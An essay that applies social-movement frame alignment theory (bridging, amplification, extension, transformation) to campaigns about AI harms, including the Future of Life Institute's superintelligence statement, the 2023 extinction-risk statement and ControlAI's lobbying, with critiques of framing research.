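# Frame bridging, amplification, extension and transformation in campaigns about AI harms

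## Frames and the four ways a movement aligns its message with its audience

Frame alignment is how a social movement makes its account of a problem fit the interests, values and beliefs of the people it wants to reach. Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) named the idea in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* and distinguished four ways to do it: frame bridging, frame amplification, frame extension and frame transformation. Sociologists have since applied these terms to many kinds of movements. They are useful for studying campaigns about artificial intelligence, which often combine several harms in one appeal. A leaflet that lists human extinction next to job losses could be any of the four, depending on who wrote it and for whom.

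The advocates fall roughly into two groups. Catastrophic-risk advocates are mainly concerned that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. One example is PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023 and campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful systems. Present-harm advocates are mainly concerned with harm that AI does now, such as bias, misinformation, job loss or harm to children. One example is the Algorithmic Justice League, which the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded to expose bias in face recognition and similar software. The labels are approximate because they reflect a person's main concern, and many people share both concerns. For example, someone might sign a letter about extinction and also work on a bill against deepfakes.

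### What a frame is

Erving Goffman gave the word "frame" its sociological sense in *Frame Analysis* (1974). *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) adopts his definition of frames as "schemata of interpretation" that let people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. A passer-by who sees a man climbing in at a ground-floor window has to decide whether he is a burglar or a householder who has lost his keys. The frame determines how the passer-by interprets the scene, which details seem important (such as whether the man is carrying a bag) and whether to phone the police. A frame also leaves things out, as a picture frame does, a comparison made in EBSCO's reference entry *Framing Theory*.

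A collective action frame is one that a movement builds to win supporters and justify action. Like any frame, it simplifies a situation to help people understand it, but activists also use it to mobilise people who might join, win over bystanders and discourage opponents. Suppose an automated system turns down a loan application. One campaigner may present the refusal as racial discrimination, another as a bank using its software to avoid responsibility, and a third as a small step in the surrender of human decisions to machines. The three could agree on every fact about the application and still recruit different people.

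Benford and Snow distinguish frames from schemas and ideologies. Psychologists use the word *schema* for the expectations that one person brings to a situation, while a collective action frame is a shared reading of events that activists negotiate together. An opinion poll records what individuals think, so it can capture only part of such a frame. An ideology is a set of beliefs, broader and more durable than a frame, that shapes someone's politics and much of their daily life. Activists draw on ideologies when they frame an issue, and those ideologies limit what they can plausibly claim.

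### The puzzle behind the 1986 paper

Snow and three fellow sociologists wanted to know why one person joins a movement when another with the same grievance does not. In the 1950s and 1960s many scholars had treated movements as an outgrowth of crowds and panics, and supposed that people joined once their discontent grew strong enough. Resource mobilisation theorists replied in the 1970s that discontent is nearly always plentiful, so the rise of a movement depends on money, organisation and personal networks. Snow and his colleagues thought both camps had overlooked that people have to interpret a grievance before they can act on it. A family whose rent has gone up may blame the landlord, the council, newcomers or bad luck, and only some of those explanations lead to a tenants' meeting. They also objected to treating participation as a single decision, since people's involvement rises and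 falls over the years, and to assuming that one theory would fit every kind of movement.

"Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation" (1986) defines frame alignment as a link between a person and an organisation such that some of the person's "interests, values and beliefs" and the organisation's "activities, goals, and ideology" are "congruent and complementary". Only some of these have to match, so a person can take part in a movement without accepting its whole outlook.

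Their evidence came from fieldwork on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements. Snow had studied Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan whose American members chanted for practical as well as spiritual benefits. Rochford had studied the Hare Krishna movement, and Benford had worked among nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas. *The Emergence, Development, and Future of the Framing Perspective* (Snow, Benford, McCammon and colleagues, 2014) cites the books and the doctoral thesis that came out of this research. Fieldwork of this sort is good for learning how activists recruit but weaker for learning about people who heard the same pitch and did not join, and this weakness caused problems for later attempts to test the theory.

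### The four processes

Frame bridging links two or more frames that are "ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected". The audience already sees the problem as the organisation does but has had no contact with it. Snow and his co-authors called such people a sentiment pool. The organisation does not need to change their minds, only to find them through friends, allied groups, the press, the telephone or the post. In the mid-1980s the newest tool for this was the computerised mailing list, which the religious right in the United States used heavily. Peace organisers in Austin did much the same on a smaller scale, drawing names from groups whose members were likely to share their views. Two organisations can also bridge to each other. For example, a disarmament group and a church peace committee that had never met might begin to sponsor the same events.

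Frame amplification is the "clarification and invigoration" of a frame that the audience already holds. People are not acting on the value or belief, perhaps because they are unsure that it applies to the case or doubt that acting on it would help. Snow and his co-authors divided amplification into two kinds. In value amplification, activists identify a value they presume their audience holds and present it as worth defending. Residents' groups in the study did this with family, property and the integrity of the neighbourhood. In belief amplification, activists try to influence five kinds of belief, about how serious the problem is, who is to blame for it, what the opponents are like, whether collective action can succeed, and whether standing up is necessary and proper.

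One of the neighbourhood campaigns used belief amplification. Residents of Austin wanted to stop the Salvation Army from moving its homeless shelter into their area. Because the public thought well of the Salvation Army, the opponents focused on the men who used the shelter, and played on an existing belief that transients were dangerous, above all to women and children. The example shows that activists who amplify a belief work with whatever the audience already thinks, including its prejudices.

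Most arguments about AI campaigns concern frame extension, in which an organisation widens its primary frame, the concern for which it exists, to include interests that are incidental to its objectives but important to potential supporters. Disarmament organisers in Austin took up racial and economic injustice in the hope of attracting minority residents, and put on rock and punk bands for young people who would not have come for the speeches. Recruiters for Nichiren Shoshu used individual conversations to find out what a stranger cared about, then presented chanting as a way to get it. Extension can attract people who care only about the added interests, and it can make an organisation less coherent.

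Activists use frame transformation when their organisation's cause makes no sense within the audience's present frame or conflicts with it, so they have to replace old understandings with new ones. Sometimes the change covers a single domain of life, which people had taken for granted or put down to misfortune and now come to see as unjust. The campaign against drink-driving, for example, taught the public to speak of crimes rather than accidents. At other times the change affects a person's whole outlook, and they interpret everything else through the new frame, as converts to Nichiren Shoshu and Hare Krishna did. Many of these converts stopped blaming other people or circumstances for their unhappiness and began to look for its cause in themselves, whereas political movements usually want people to see what they thought was a private fault as a public wrong.

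Bridging requires almost no persuasion of the audience, while transformation requires a great deal. Extension is unusual in that the organisation does most of the adapting. Snow and his co-authors also described alignment as an "interactional and ongoing accomplishment", meaning that recruits and organisers work it out between them and have to keep renewing it. Critics have since objected that the four processes overlap in practice.

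### Diagnosis, remedy and the call to act

The four processes concern the fit between a message and its audience. Snow and Benford's three "core framing tasks", proposed in 1988, concern what the message has to contain. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and assigns blame for it. Prognostic framing sets out a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to join in. Snow and Benford's version is the best known, but the scheme is older. In her reading notes for *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin course on social movements, Pamela Oliver traces it to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson and asks students to consider whether his successors improved his ideas or just repackaged them.

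People who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about its cause. Benford found that peace groups in the 1980s were bitterly divided over whether to blame the nuclear threat on moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both of the superpowers. People may also direct their anger at someone other than those they blame. Benford and Snow describe a survey of Dutch farmers who held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government, or at politics in general. Many movements identify an injustice, with victims and a culpable authority, and the theorist William Gamson claimed that every collective action frame does so. Benford and Snow reject this claim as too sweeping because religious and self-help movements often do not identify an injustice, though they grant that movements for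 political or economic change nearly always do.

In the research so far, a diagnosis narrows the choice of remedies. Someone who blames the nuclear threat on runaway technology is unlikely to be satisfied with a change of president. Organisations that share a diagnosis can still disagree about the remedy, which Benford and Snow count among the main things that divide groups within a movement. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it outright, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. Each group knew that it needed the other. Rivals and authorities also shape the remedy. When opponents attack a proposal, activists have to defend it and often make it more specific than they otherwise would have.

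The findings on motivation are the most awkward for people who campaign on extinction. Benford studied how activists in the nuclear disarmament movement persuaded each other to act, and found four vocabularies: severity (the danger is terrible), urgency (there is little time), efficacy (we can make a difference) and propriety (it is our duty). The more the activists stressed the severity and urgency of the threat, the less they felt able to do anything about it, and they compensated by speaking of duty. The study covered only people already active in one movement, but the same difficulty seems likely to arise with warnings that AI could kill everyone within a few years, which are about as severe and urgent as a message can be.

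The Dutch psychologist Bert Klandermans distinguishes consensus mobilisation, which wins agreement, from action mobilisation, which gets people who agree to take part. Of the three framing tasks, diagnosis and remedy mostly serve consensus mobilisation, while motivational framing mostly serves action mobilisation. In most movements, many more people agree than take part.

### Why some frames strike a chord

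Resonance is the degree to which an audience finds a frame credible and relevant to their lives. Benford and Snow divide it into six parts, three of which concern credibility. First, a frame has to be consistent, meaning that an organisation's claims fit with each other and with its conduct. An organisation that warned of human extinction while taking money from the firms it accused would have trouble meeting this requirement. Second, a frame needs evidence, by which they mean something in the world that the audience can recognise as a sign that the claim is true. Signs that persuade one audience may look worthless to another. Third, a frame needs speakers whom the audience considers knowledgeable or trustworthy.

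The remaining three parts affect salience. Centrality is how much the beliefs and values in the frame matter in the audience's lives. Someone may sincerely agree that a thing is bad but rank it twentieth among their concerns. Fit with experience, which Benford and Snow call experiential commensurability, is whether the frame relates to what people have seen and felt for themselves or is abstract and distant. Fit with cultural stories, or narrative fidelity, is whether the frame matches the stories and myths the audience grew up with.

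Zuo and Benford (1995) use the last two to explain the Chinese democracy movement of 1989. Economic reform, a regime in crisis, delayed repression and the presence of foreign journalists all helped the students, but they argue that these conditions do not explain how fast and how widely the protest spread. The students had little organisation and few media of their own, but they took over existing networks and framed their protest in ways that matched what ordinary people had noticed around them and echoed traditional narratives, including Confucian ones. Because they expected the state to call them counter-revolutionaries, they kept their proposals reformist and chose tactics that recalled traditional stories of self-sacrifice and devotion to the community.

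The account is persuasive, but in case studies like this one, observers can easily call a frame resonant once it has succeeded, which does little to explain the success. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, avoids some of this problem by comparing how different frames resonated with people who took part in protests. Frames that appealed to everyday life resonated more than abstract, technical or distant ones, and frames that blamed a specific person or organisation resonated more than those that blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. These findings seem to favour a message about a named company and a harm people have encountered over one about future superhuman systems. But they come from people who had already joined a demonstration, so they may not hold for people who are not yet involved in a cause.

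### Does alignment lead to participation?

Snow and his co-authors' basic premise was that frame alignment, "of one variety or another", is a necessary condition for movement participation of any kind or intensity. For a long time, scholars mostly assumed this and went on describing frames. Benford, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, said in 1997 that the time seemed "ripe for systematic empirical studies" of movement framing. As late as 2009, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp observed that nobody had a measure of how closely a person aligned with a movement, so the idea was untestable for the time being.

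De Vydt and Ketelaars (2020), in *Linking consensus to action*, reviewed the little evidence available and found only one study that compared the alignment of participants and non-participants, a survey of Bread for the World, an American organisation against hunger. Members whose views were closer to the organisation's participated more. But the researchers asked about views after the activity, and taking part may have changed them. An experiment on human rights campaigns avoided this problem by showing people different frames, and found that exposure increased both their support for the issue and their readiness to take part in a petition. That is evidence about the effect of hearing a frame, not of sharing it. Other researchers had found that people join protests for many reasons, some unrelated to ideas, and that agreement does not always precede action.

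De Vydt and Ketelaars then ran their own test, using a demonstration in Brussels on 20 March 2016. Heart over Hard, a Belgian coalition of more than 1,500 groups including trade unions and environmental organisations, had called the march to protest against a right-wing government's policies, and 14,000 people came. The researchers wrote to the 20,502 working addresses of people who had signed the coalition's founding declaration. In the weeks before the march they asked four open questions: what problem the respondent would want to address by marching, who or what was to blame, what should be done, and who should do it. Afterwards they asked the same people whether they had gone. They received 2,646 usable responses.

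To measure alignment, the researchers broke the coalition's platform into 76 points and compared each respondent's answers with them. One person, for example, named racism, climate change and the erosion of privacy. The platform covered racism and climate but not privacy, so that answer counted as two matches and one miss. Respondents averaged about three matches. The coders did not always agree, which is unsurprising given how much interpretation the task requires.

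Alignment made a modest difference. With other factors held at their averages, the model predicted a 34% chance that a respondent with no matches would say they intended to march, compared with 50% for a respondent with five or more. The predicted chances of actually marching were 28% and 37%. Alignment affected marching only through intention, since it no longer predicted who turned up once the researchers accounted for people's plans. About three in ten of those who had said they intended to march did not.

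Other factors predicted intention better than alignment did. The researchers dropped one factor at a time from their model and measured how much its fit worsened. Dropping alignment worsened the fit by 0.006, about the same as dropping interest in politics. Dropping the belief that the march could achieve its goal worsened it by 0.026. Whether anyone had asked the respondent to come was by far the strongest factor they measured, and dropping it worsened the fit by 0.072.

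This weakens the 1986 claim but does not refute it. Everyone in the sample had already signed a declaration supporting the coalition, so the study could not compare sympathisers with people who had no sympathy, and De Vydt and Ketelaars expect alignment to matter more at the earlier stage, when people become sympathisers. The study also cannot settle whether alignment is strictly necessary, because only 2.2% of respondents, fewer than sixty people, had no match with the platform, and even they had signed. It does show that, among people who already lean towards a cause, closer agreement with the organisers' view of the problem has a limited effect on turnout. Organisers have other reasons to want close agreement. Ketelaars et al. (2017) argue in *Protesters on message* that a crowd that shares its organisers' frame sends politicians a clearer signal, and that leaders who negotiate on its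 behalf are then more likely to represent what its members want.

The Brussels study is also relevant to campaigns that combine issues. De Vydt and Ketelaars measured alignment both as the number of points a respondent shared with the organisers and as the proportion of the respondent's answers that matched. The number predicted intention to march, while the proportion predicted it only weakly and did not significantly predict marching itself. They conclude that having a lot in common with the organisers matters more than having everything in common, so supporters who disagree with an organisation on some points remain willing to march for it. Part of this result may be due to keen people writing longer answers. When the researchers counted only the first statement in each answer, the scores correlated fairly well with the originals (0.72), which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.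 The platform was also unusually broad, with five themes from taxation to migration, and they suspect that agreement would count for more where an organisation's message is narrow.

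## How to tell which process a campaign is using

The 1986 definitions are easier to repeat than to apply. Benford (1997), in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, conceded that framing researchers, himself included, had produced "essentially no operational definitions" for anyone who wanted to test their ideas. Someone who wants to classify an AI campaign therefore has to turn the definitions into questions. Four are enough for most cases:

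1. What is the sponsor's primary frame, the concern for which it exists?
2. Does the audience already hold the frame on offer?
3. Is the added concern new to the sponsor, or does it belong to a partner who keeps it?
4. Does the text change the diagnosis or only add to it?

The evidence for a sponsor's primary frame should come from its founding documents, spending and demands, ideally from before the campaign began. Inferring the frame from the campaign text would be circular, since that text is what is being classified. Demands and budgets are better evidence than lists of worries. If an organisation mentions job loss in every leaflet but has never asked a legislature for anything about jobs, job loss is probably not part of its primary frame.

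If people already hold the campaign's frame and only lack contact with the organisation, the process is bridging. If they hold only the value or belief underlying the frame, it is amplification. If they hold neither, the process depends on who is expected to change. An organisation that takes up the audience's concerns is extending its frame, while one that asks the audience to change its view of the issue is attempting a transformation.

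Extension and bridging between organisations differ in who owns the added concern. Suppose a catastrophic-risk group prints a leaflet about extinction that includes a paragraph on redundancies. If the group wrote the paragraph itself to attract office workers, that is extension. If a trade union wrote it, co-signed the leaflet and went on running its own jobs campaign, that is bridging. A rough sign of bridging is that the paragraph would disappear if the union pulled out.

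Adding a harm to a text does not change the diagnosis. A leaflet that warns of both extinction and unemployment names two problems without giving a new explanation of either. A writer who blames both on a few unaccountable companies offers a new diagnosis, and readers who had put their redundancy down to bad luck would have to change their understanding to accept it. For readers who already distrusted those companies, it would only amplify their existing view.

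| Process | The audience beforehand | What the sponsor does | The diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Holds the frame but has no link to the sponsor | Makes contact, or joins a partner who keeps its own concern | Stays the same |
| Amplification | Holds the value or belief but does not act on it | Stresses that value or belief | Stays the same, with more force |
| Extension | Cares mainly about something else | Takes up that concern beside its primary frame | Gains an item |
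| Transformation | Holds a frame in which the cause makes no sense | Offers a different understanding of the problem | Gives way to a new one |

### One statement, several audiences

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published online on 22 October 2025, is a good text to try this on because it is short and its signatories are unusually mixed. They want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

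The preamble to the demand begins with a concession that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", then lists concerns about the companies' plans: economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security and, finally, "potential human extinction". These concerns are all about superintelligence, and the list omits harms from current systems, such as bias and deepfakes. The statement is therefore not quite a linked message, meaning a campaign text that sets extinction or loss of control beside one or more present harms, although economic obsolescence comes close to the present worry about jobs. The demand is narrower than the list, since a ban on superintelligence would not help a translator who has already lost her work to software.

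Most of the signatures came quickly. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 at the launch, and around the end of the month the Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at almost 65,000. By July 2026 the total had risen only to 71,390. The early signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Fortune (2025) noted the range of policy figures, from Steve Bannon, an ally of Donald Trump, to Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Prince Harry, the Pope's adviser on AI and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals also signed.

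The sponsor's primary frame is fairly clear. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) says the institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology "away from extreme large-scale risks". This is the launch release, although the institute's website dates it to March 2026. The rest of the classification is harder because the answers to the other questions depend on the reader.

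The statement was amplification for people who already feared extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 open letter on extinction risk, told its newsletter readers that the new statement built on earlier letters, including its own. Those readers already accepted the danger but may have needed to know how many others agreed. The institute published the statement to create "common knowledge" of how much opposition already existed among specialists and well-known people. This amplifies one of the five kinds of belief in the 1986 paper, the belief that collective action can succeed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the same point when he told The National (2025) that companies were still racing only "because nobody is speaking out against it".

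Much of the American public may also belong in this group. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Such polls are weaker evidence of an existing belief than they look, since many respondents had probably thought little about superintelligence before the poll. Tegmark went further, claiming that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone, including people with no opinion, except the 5% who backed the current unregulated course.

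Ekō's members fit bridging better. Ekō, an online campaigning group that mostly targets large corporations, ran the same petition for its own supporters, and about 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures (7%) came from its version. If those supporters already believed that technology companies were taking unacceptable risks, they lacked only a connection to the institute, which the shared petition supplied. Nobody has published what they believed beforehand, so this classification rests on an assumption about what kind of people join Ekō.

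Extension is the most likely reading for people with more everyday worries, such as jobs or children. Tegmark told a general newspaper that the companies were building machines "vastly better than humans at everything, making us economically obsolete". The Daily Beast led its coverage of the same statement with extinction. In the launch release, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt went further than Tegmark. He complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and claimed that this is what the big companies mean by superintelligence. None of that is in the statement, but the institute published his reasons beside those of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote about extinction.

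I would not insist on the extension label based on the preamble alone, because a strict coder could object that the economic obsolescence of the whole human race is itself an extreme large-scale risk, so the institute added nothing.

The institute's later conduct is better evidence than a list of worries, because the institute committed money and staff to addressing a present harm. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and in March it agreed to work with Florida's state agencies on harm to families from AI companion apps.

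Few readers would have needed a frame transformation to sign. The opening concession lets someone who likes AI tools sign without changing their view of them, since signing means opposing only the companies' ambitions. Signatories did not have to agree on the remedy either. The institute's newsletter announced a ban, while Russell said in the launch release that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

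The process a campaign is using therefore depends on its sponsor, text and audience, and the text alone often cannot settle the classification. Changing the sponsor can change the classification, just as changing the audience can. If a teachers' union had written the same preamble, obsolescence would be its primary concern and extinction the addition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 includes the same demand as one of more than thirty principles, and its endorsers include unions and churches. For each classification, a coder should record the sponsor, text and audience, along with the evidence for what the audience believed. Where that evidence is missing, the coder should enter "amplification or bridging" rather than choose one.

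### What the critics would change

Benford's 1997 essay lists seven faults in framing research, most of which could spoil a study of AI campaigns. He thought researchers neglected systematic comparison. They tended to start from a successful mobilisation, look back at what activists had said and assume the words had caused the success, and they rarely studied framings that failed. Researchers studying AI campaigns could easily make the same mistake, because people remember the famous open letters. A fair sample would include petitions that stalled at a few hundred names.

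He also complained of a bias towards description. He listed more than fifty frames his colleagues had named, including a "killer drunk" frame and a "wild boys" frame, and concluded that the term had become a cliché. Someone who finds an obsolescence frame, a dignity frame and a security frame in the superintelligence statement has only relabelled its preamble. Sorting campaigns into four processes is also just description, unless the coder also asks what difference the choice of process made.

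Benford also faulted researchers for studying frames as finished products and paying less attention to how people argued over them and revised them, a tendency he called static. Researchers also wrote as though movements themselves could speak and interpret, when only the people in them can, which is part of what he meant by reification. For AI campaigns, this means dating every classification, since an organisation's primary frame may change over time. It also means finding out who drafted a text and who objected to the draft, since a description such as "the institute extended its frame" may hide a disagreement among its staff.

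Benford also raised the neglect of emotion under this heading, and he blamed the 1986 paper he had co-written. In an unpublished comment on that paper, the sociologist Raymond Schmitt had asked why activists could amplify values and beliefs but not emotions. Benford agreed, and discussed "affective amplification" in his doctoral thesis. The four questions have the same gap because they concern what an audience thinks. A speaker addressing parents whose children came to harm after using a chatbot may appeal entirely to their grief and anger, without adding to their beliefs. A coder should note the emotion separately.

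The remaining faults are reductionism, elite bias and a tendency to treat frames as monolithic. Reductionism here means explaining collective interpretation by individual psychology, as an analyst would by treating a poll as a frame. Elite bias comes from relying on leaders, press coverage and official documents. An analyst of the superintelligence statement could easily fall into this bias, because the institute published the reasons of perhaps a dozen well-known signatories, while the other 71,000 left only their names. Frames are not monolithic because, as Benford observed, each participant brings several ways of interpreting a situation. One person may have signed because she feared extinction and was also worried about her job, which would make the statement both amplification and extension for her.

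In 2000, Oliver and Johnston argued in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* that researchers were using "frame" as a synonym for ideology, which they defined as a system of ideas that joins a theory of society to values and norms for action. Their best example is abortion in the United States. Both sides adopted the language of civil rights, one for the fetus's right to life and the other for the woman's right to control a fundamental part of her own life. A researcher who uses one word for both concepts cannot describe how the two sides shared a frame while holding opposed ideologies.

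The distinction between frames and ideologies matters when coding the superintelligence statement. Bannon and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed the same text, but that doesn't mean they share a theory of society. The definition of bridging requires "ideologically congruent" frames, which is sensibly read as congruent on the issue at hand. A stricter reading could rule out any bridge between their followers. The distinction may also explain why better wording does not settle some disputes between catastrophic-risk and present-harm advocates. If one side has a theory of corporate power and the other a theory of machine intelligence, they disagree about how the world works. Oliver and Johnston made a similar point about Benford's study of quarrels in the peace movement, which they thought came mostly from the differences between moderates, liberals and radicals.

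They also compared frame alignment to marketing. They argued that bridging, amplification and extension take the audience's ideology largely as given, and that activists in this theory change only how they package their ideas. Ideologies have to be learned, usually over a long time and through repeated contact with people who hold them. This suggests two cautions. A coder who labels every added harm "extension" assumes that the sponsor is only repackaging its ideas, but its staff may have sincerely come to believe that job loss is part of the same problem. A leaflet or an open letter is also unlikely to transform anyone by itself, so evidence of transformation is more likely to turn up in courses, reading groups and friendships.

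In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology*, Snow and Benford agreed that frames and ideologies differ and that scholars need both concepts. They denied having proposed to drop ideology, which appears in their 1986 definition of alignment, and argued that few people hold their values and beliefs in a tidy system. They said their critics had focused on the noun "frame" and neglected "framing", an activity that researchers can watch in meetings and arguments. Borrowing a phrase from the circle of the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin, they wrote that collective action frames exist "not within us, but between us". They did not directly answer the charge that three of the four processes leave the audience's ideology unchanged.

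Most studies of AI campaigns would not meet the standard set in their reply. If framing happens between people, the best evidence comes from drafting meetings, doorstep conversations and group-chat arguments, and the published text is only what remains afterwards. Snow and Benford also expected the most framing when events contradict a group's beliefs or when rival beliefs threaten to split it. For example, an advocate who had forecast a disaster by a certain year would need to reframe if the year passed without one. Classifying an organisation's texts from both before and after such a moment would reveal more than classifying either set alone.

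### Framing theory applied to AI since 2025

Recent researchers have applied framing theory to AI, though the studies described here do not sort campaigns by the four processes. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that policymakers in the United Kingdom changed their approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. Officials are also an audience for campaigns, and the same campaign may be extension for the public and amplification for officials.

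*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studies posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and is an extreme case of trying to identify a framing process from the text alone. It uses "frame entrepreneur", a term for one of the few people who do most of a movement's framing, as an analogy for the agents' posts. The researchers acknowledge that alignment in Snow and Benford's account is strategic work, and that they cannot observe whether the posts are strategic "in any meaningful sense". Someone who codes human campaigns from their leaflets has the same difficulty, but can ask the author what a leaflet was meant to do.

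The largest of these studies concerns audiences. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They used software to find recurring topics in the texts, then asked the interviewees how they made sense of those topics. People disagreed over whether AI comes from rules that engineers design or from capabilities that emerge as systems grow, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up its development. The interviewees used frames to cope with practical difficulties such as keeping up with the news, talking to family and colleagues, and deciding who is responsible for AI's consequences.

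This helps in judging what an audience already believes. Someone who thinks of AI as a passive tool would probably need a transformation before a warning about loss of control made sense, whereas someone who already sees it as a kind of mind might need only amplification. But Anthis and his colleagues call their contribution mainly descriptive, and they recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn, so the interviewees are people who work with AI, not the public that campaigners want to reach. The newspaper articles end in June 2024 and the posts in April 2023, so a coder who used them to judge what readers believed when the superintelligence statement appeared would be relying on evidence more than a year old.

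## The case for campaigning on extinction risk alone

An organisation that campaigns only on extinction doesn't take up its audience's other concerns, so it is not extending its frame. It has to find people who already share its fear, strengthen something other people already believe, or change their minds. Its audience is likely to be smaller at first, because most people have more familiar worries about AI. Supporters think the approach is worth a smaller audience, partly because it lets them say what they believe.

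Catastrophic-risk advocates think AI could kill everyone. If they campaign on deepfakes to win votes for a treaty on superintelligence, they conceal their main reason for campaigning, and people who find out may distrust everything else they have said. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit based in Britain, makes a point of telling lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words". Framing research offers a little support for this approach. Benford and Snow cite a study of Operation Rescue, an American anti-abortion group that professed nonviolence but used tactics at odds with it, which hurt its chances of wider support. But the argument from honesty only counts against people who add harms for effect, since someone who sincerely worries about both deepfakes and extinction conceals nothing by mentioning both.

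A single message also makes it easier to ask for one thing. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, a demand that a lawmaker can answer with yes or no. The nuclear disarmament movement offers a precedent. Most early campaigns pressed the United States or the Soviet Union to give up its own weapons. The defence researcher Randall Forsberg instead proposed a freeze, in which the two countries would halt the arms race together, in a way that each could verify, and then begin to reverse it. According to Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), she told a meeting of one of the largest anti-nuclear coalitions that if they made this change "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". However, Forsberg changed only the remedy, and a voter could support the freeze out of fear of war or dislike of military spending. The precedent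 therefore supports campaigning on a single demand more clearly than campaigning on a single danger.

Governments also find it harder to satisfy such a campaign by acting on other harms. Suppose campaigners ask for protection from extinction, deepfakes and biased hiring software. A government could ban deepfakes, require audits of hiring software and announce that it had dealt with most of the list, while AI companies went on building more powerful systems. If the campaigners had asked only for protection from extinction, they could reply that nothing had changed.

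Gerhards and Rucht, who compared two West German campaigns of the late 1980s, hypothesised that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups and mobilise more people. Benford and Snow note that the hypothesis applies only if campaigners can connect the problems plausibly. Advocates of campaigning on extinction alone can reply that few people see a plausible connection between a biased hiring tool and the end of humanity. Experiments that compare messages about extinction with messages about other harms would settle this better than argument.

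### Three campaigns and the beliefs they amplify

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023, called for the world to treat the danger that AI could cause human extinction as a priority, alongside threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison shows how seriously to take the danger, and does not link it to harms that AI causes now.

The organisers wrote the statement primarily for people who already feared extinction from AI. They explained in a preamble that experts were discussing many urgent risks from AI but could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. They wanted to remove that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many others were concerned. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can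 discuss without seeming eccentric. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that he had kept the text short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, a summary of the newspaper's report, describes the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously expressed their concerns only in private. This is a fairly pure case of belief amplification, since the signatories already believed in the danger and needed only to know that others did too.

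For the general public, the statement amplified trust in experts and fear of nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few came from the nuclear field, such as Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. For readers who followed her work, the statement was closer to frame bridging than to amplification.

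Campaigners soon strengthened the nuclear comparison. The signatories had agreed only that the risks of extinction from AI and of nuclear war deserve priority together, which a person could accept while thinking nuclear war much more likely. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the AI risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, credits "top experts" with the view that it is "on par with nuclear war".

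Relying on experts also exposed the statement to suspicion, because several of the most prominent signatories ran the companies building the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) appeared under a headline that raised the possibility of a marketing ploy. Readers who distrusted technology executives had a reason to discount the warning.

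ControlAI turned the same fear into a demand and took it to legislators. It has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and more than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign. According to its 2026 report, about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign, a rate it achieved with fewer than fifteen staff. In the United States, where it describes itself as strictly non-partisan, it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. The conversion rate is impressive, but lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more interested than those who decline, and signing a statement carries little risk for a backbencher.

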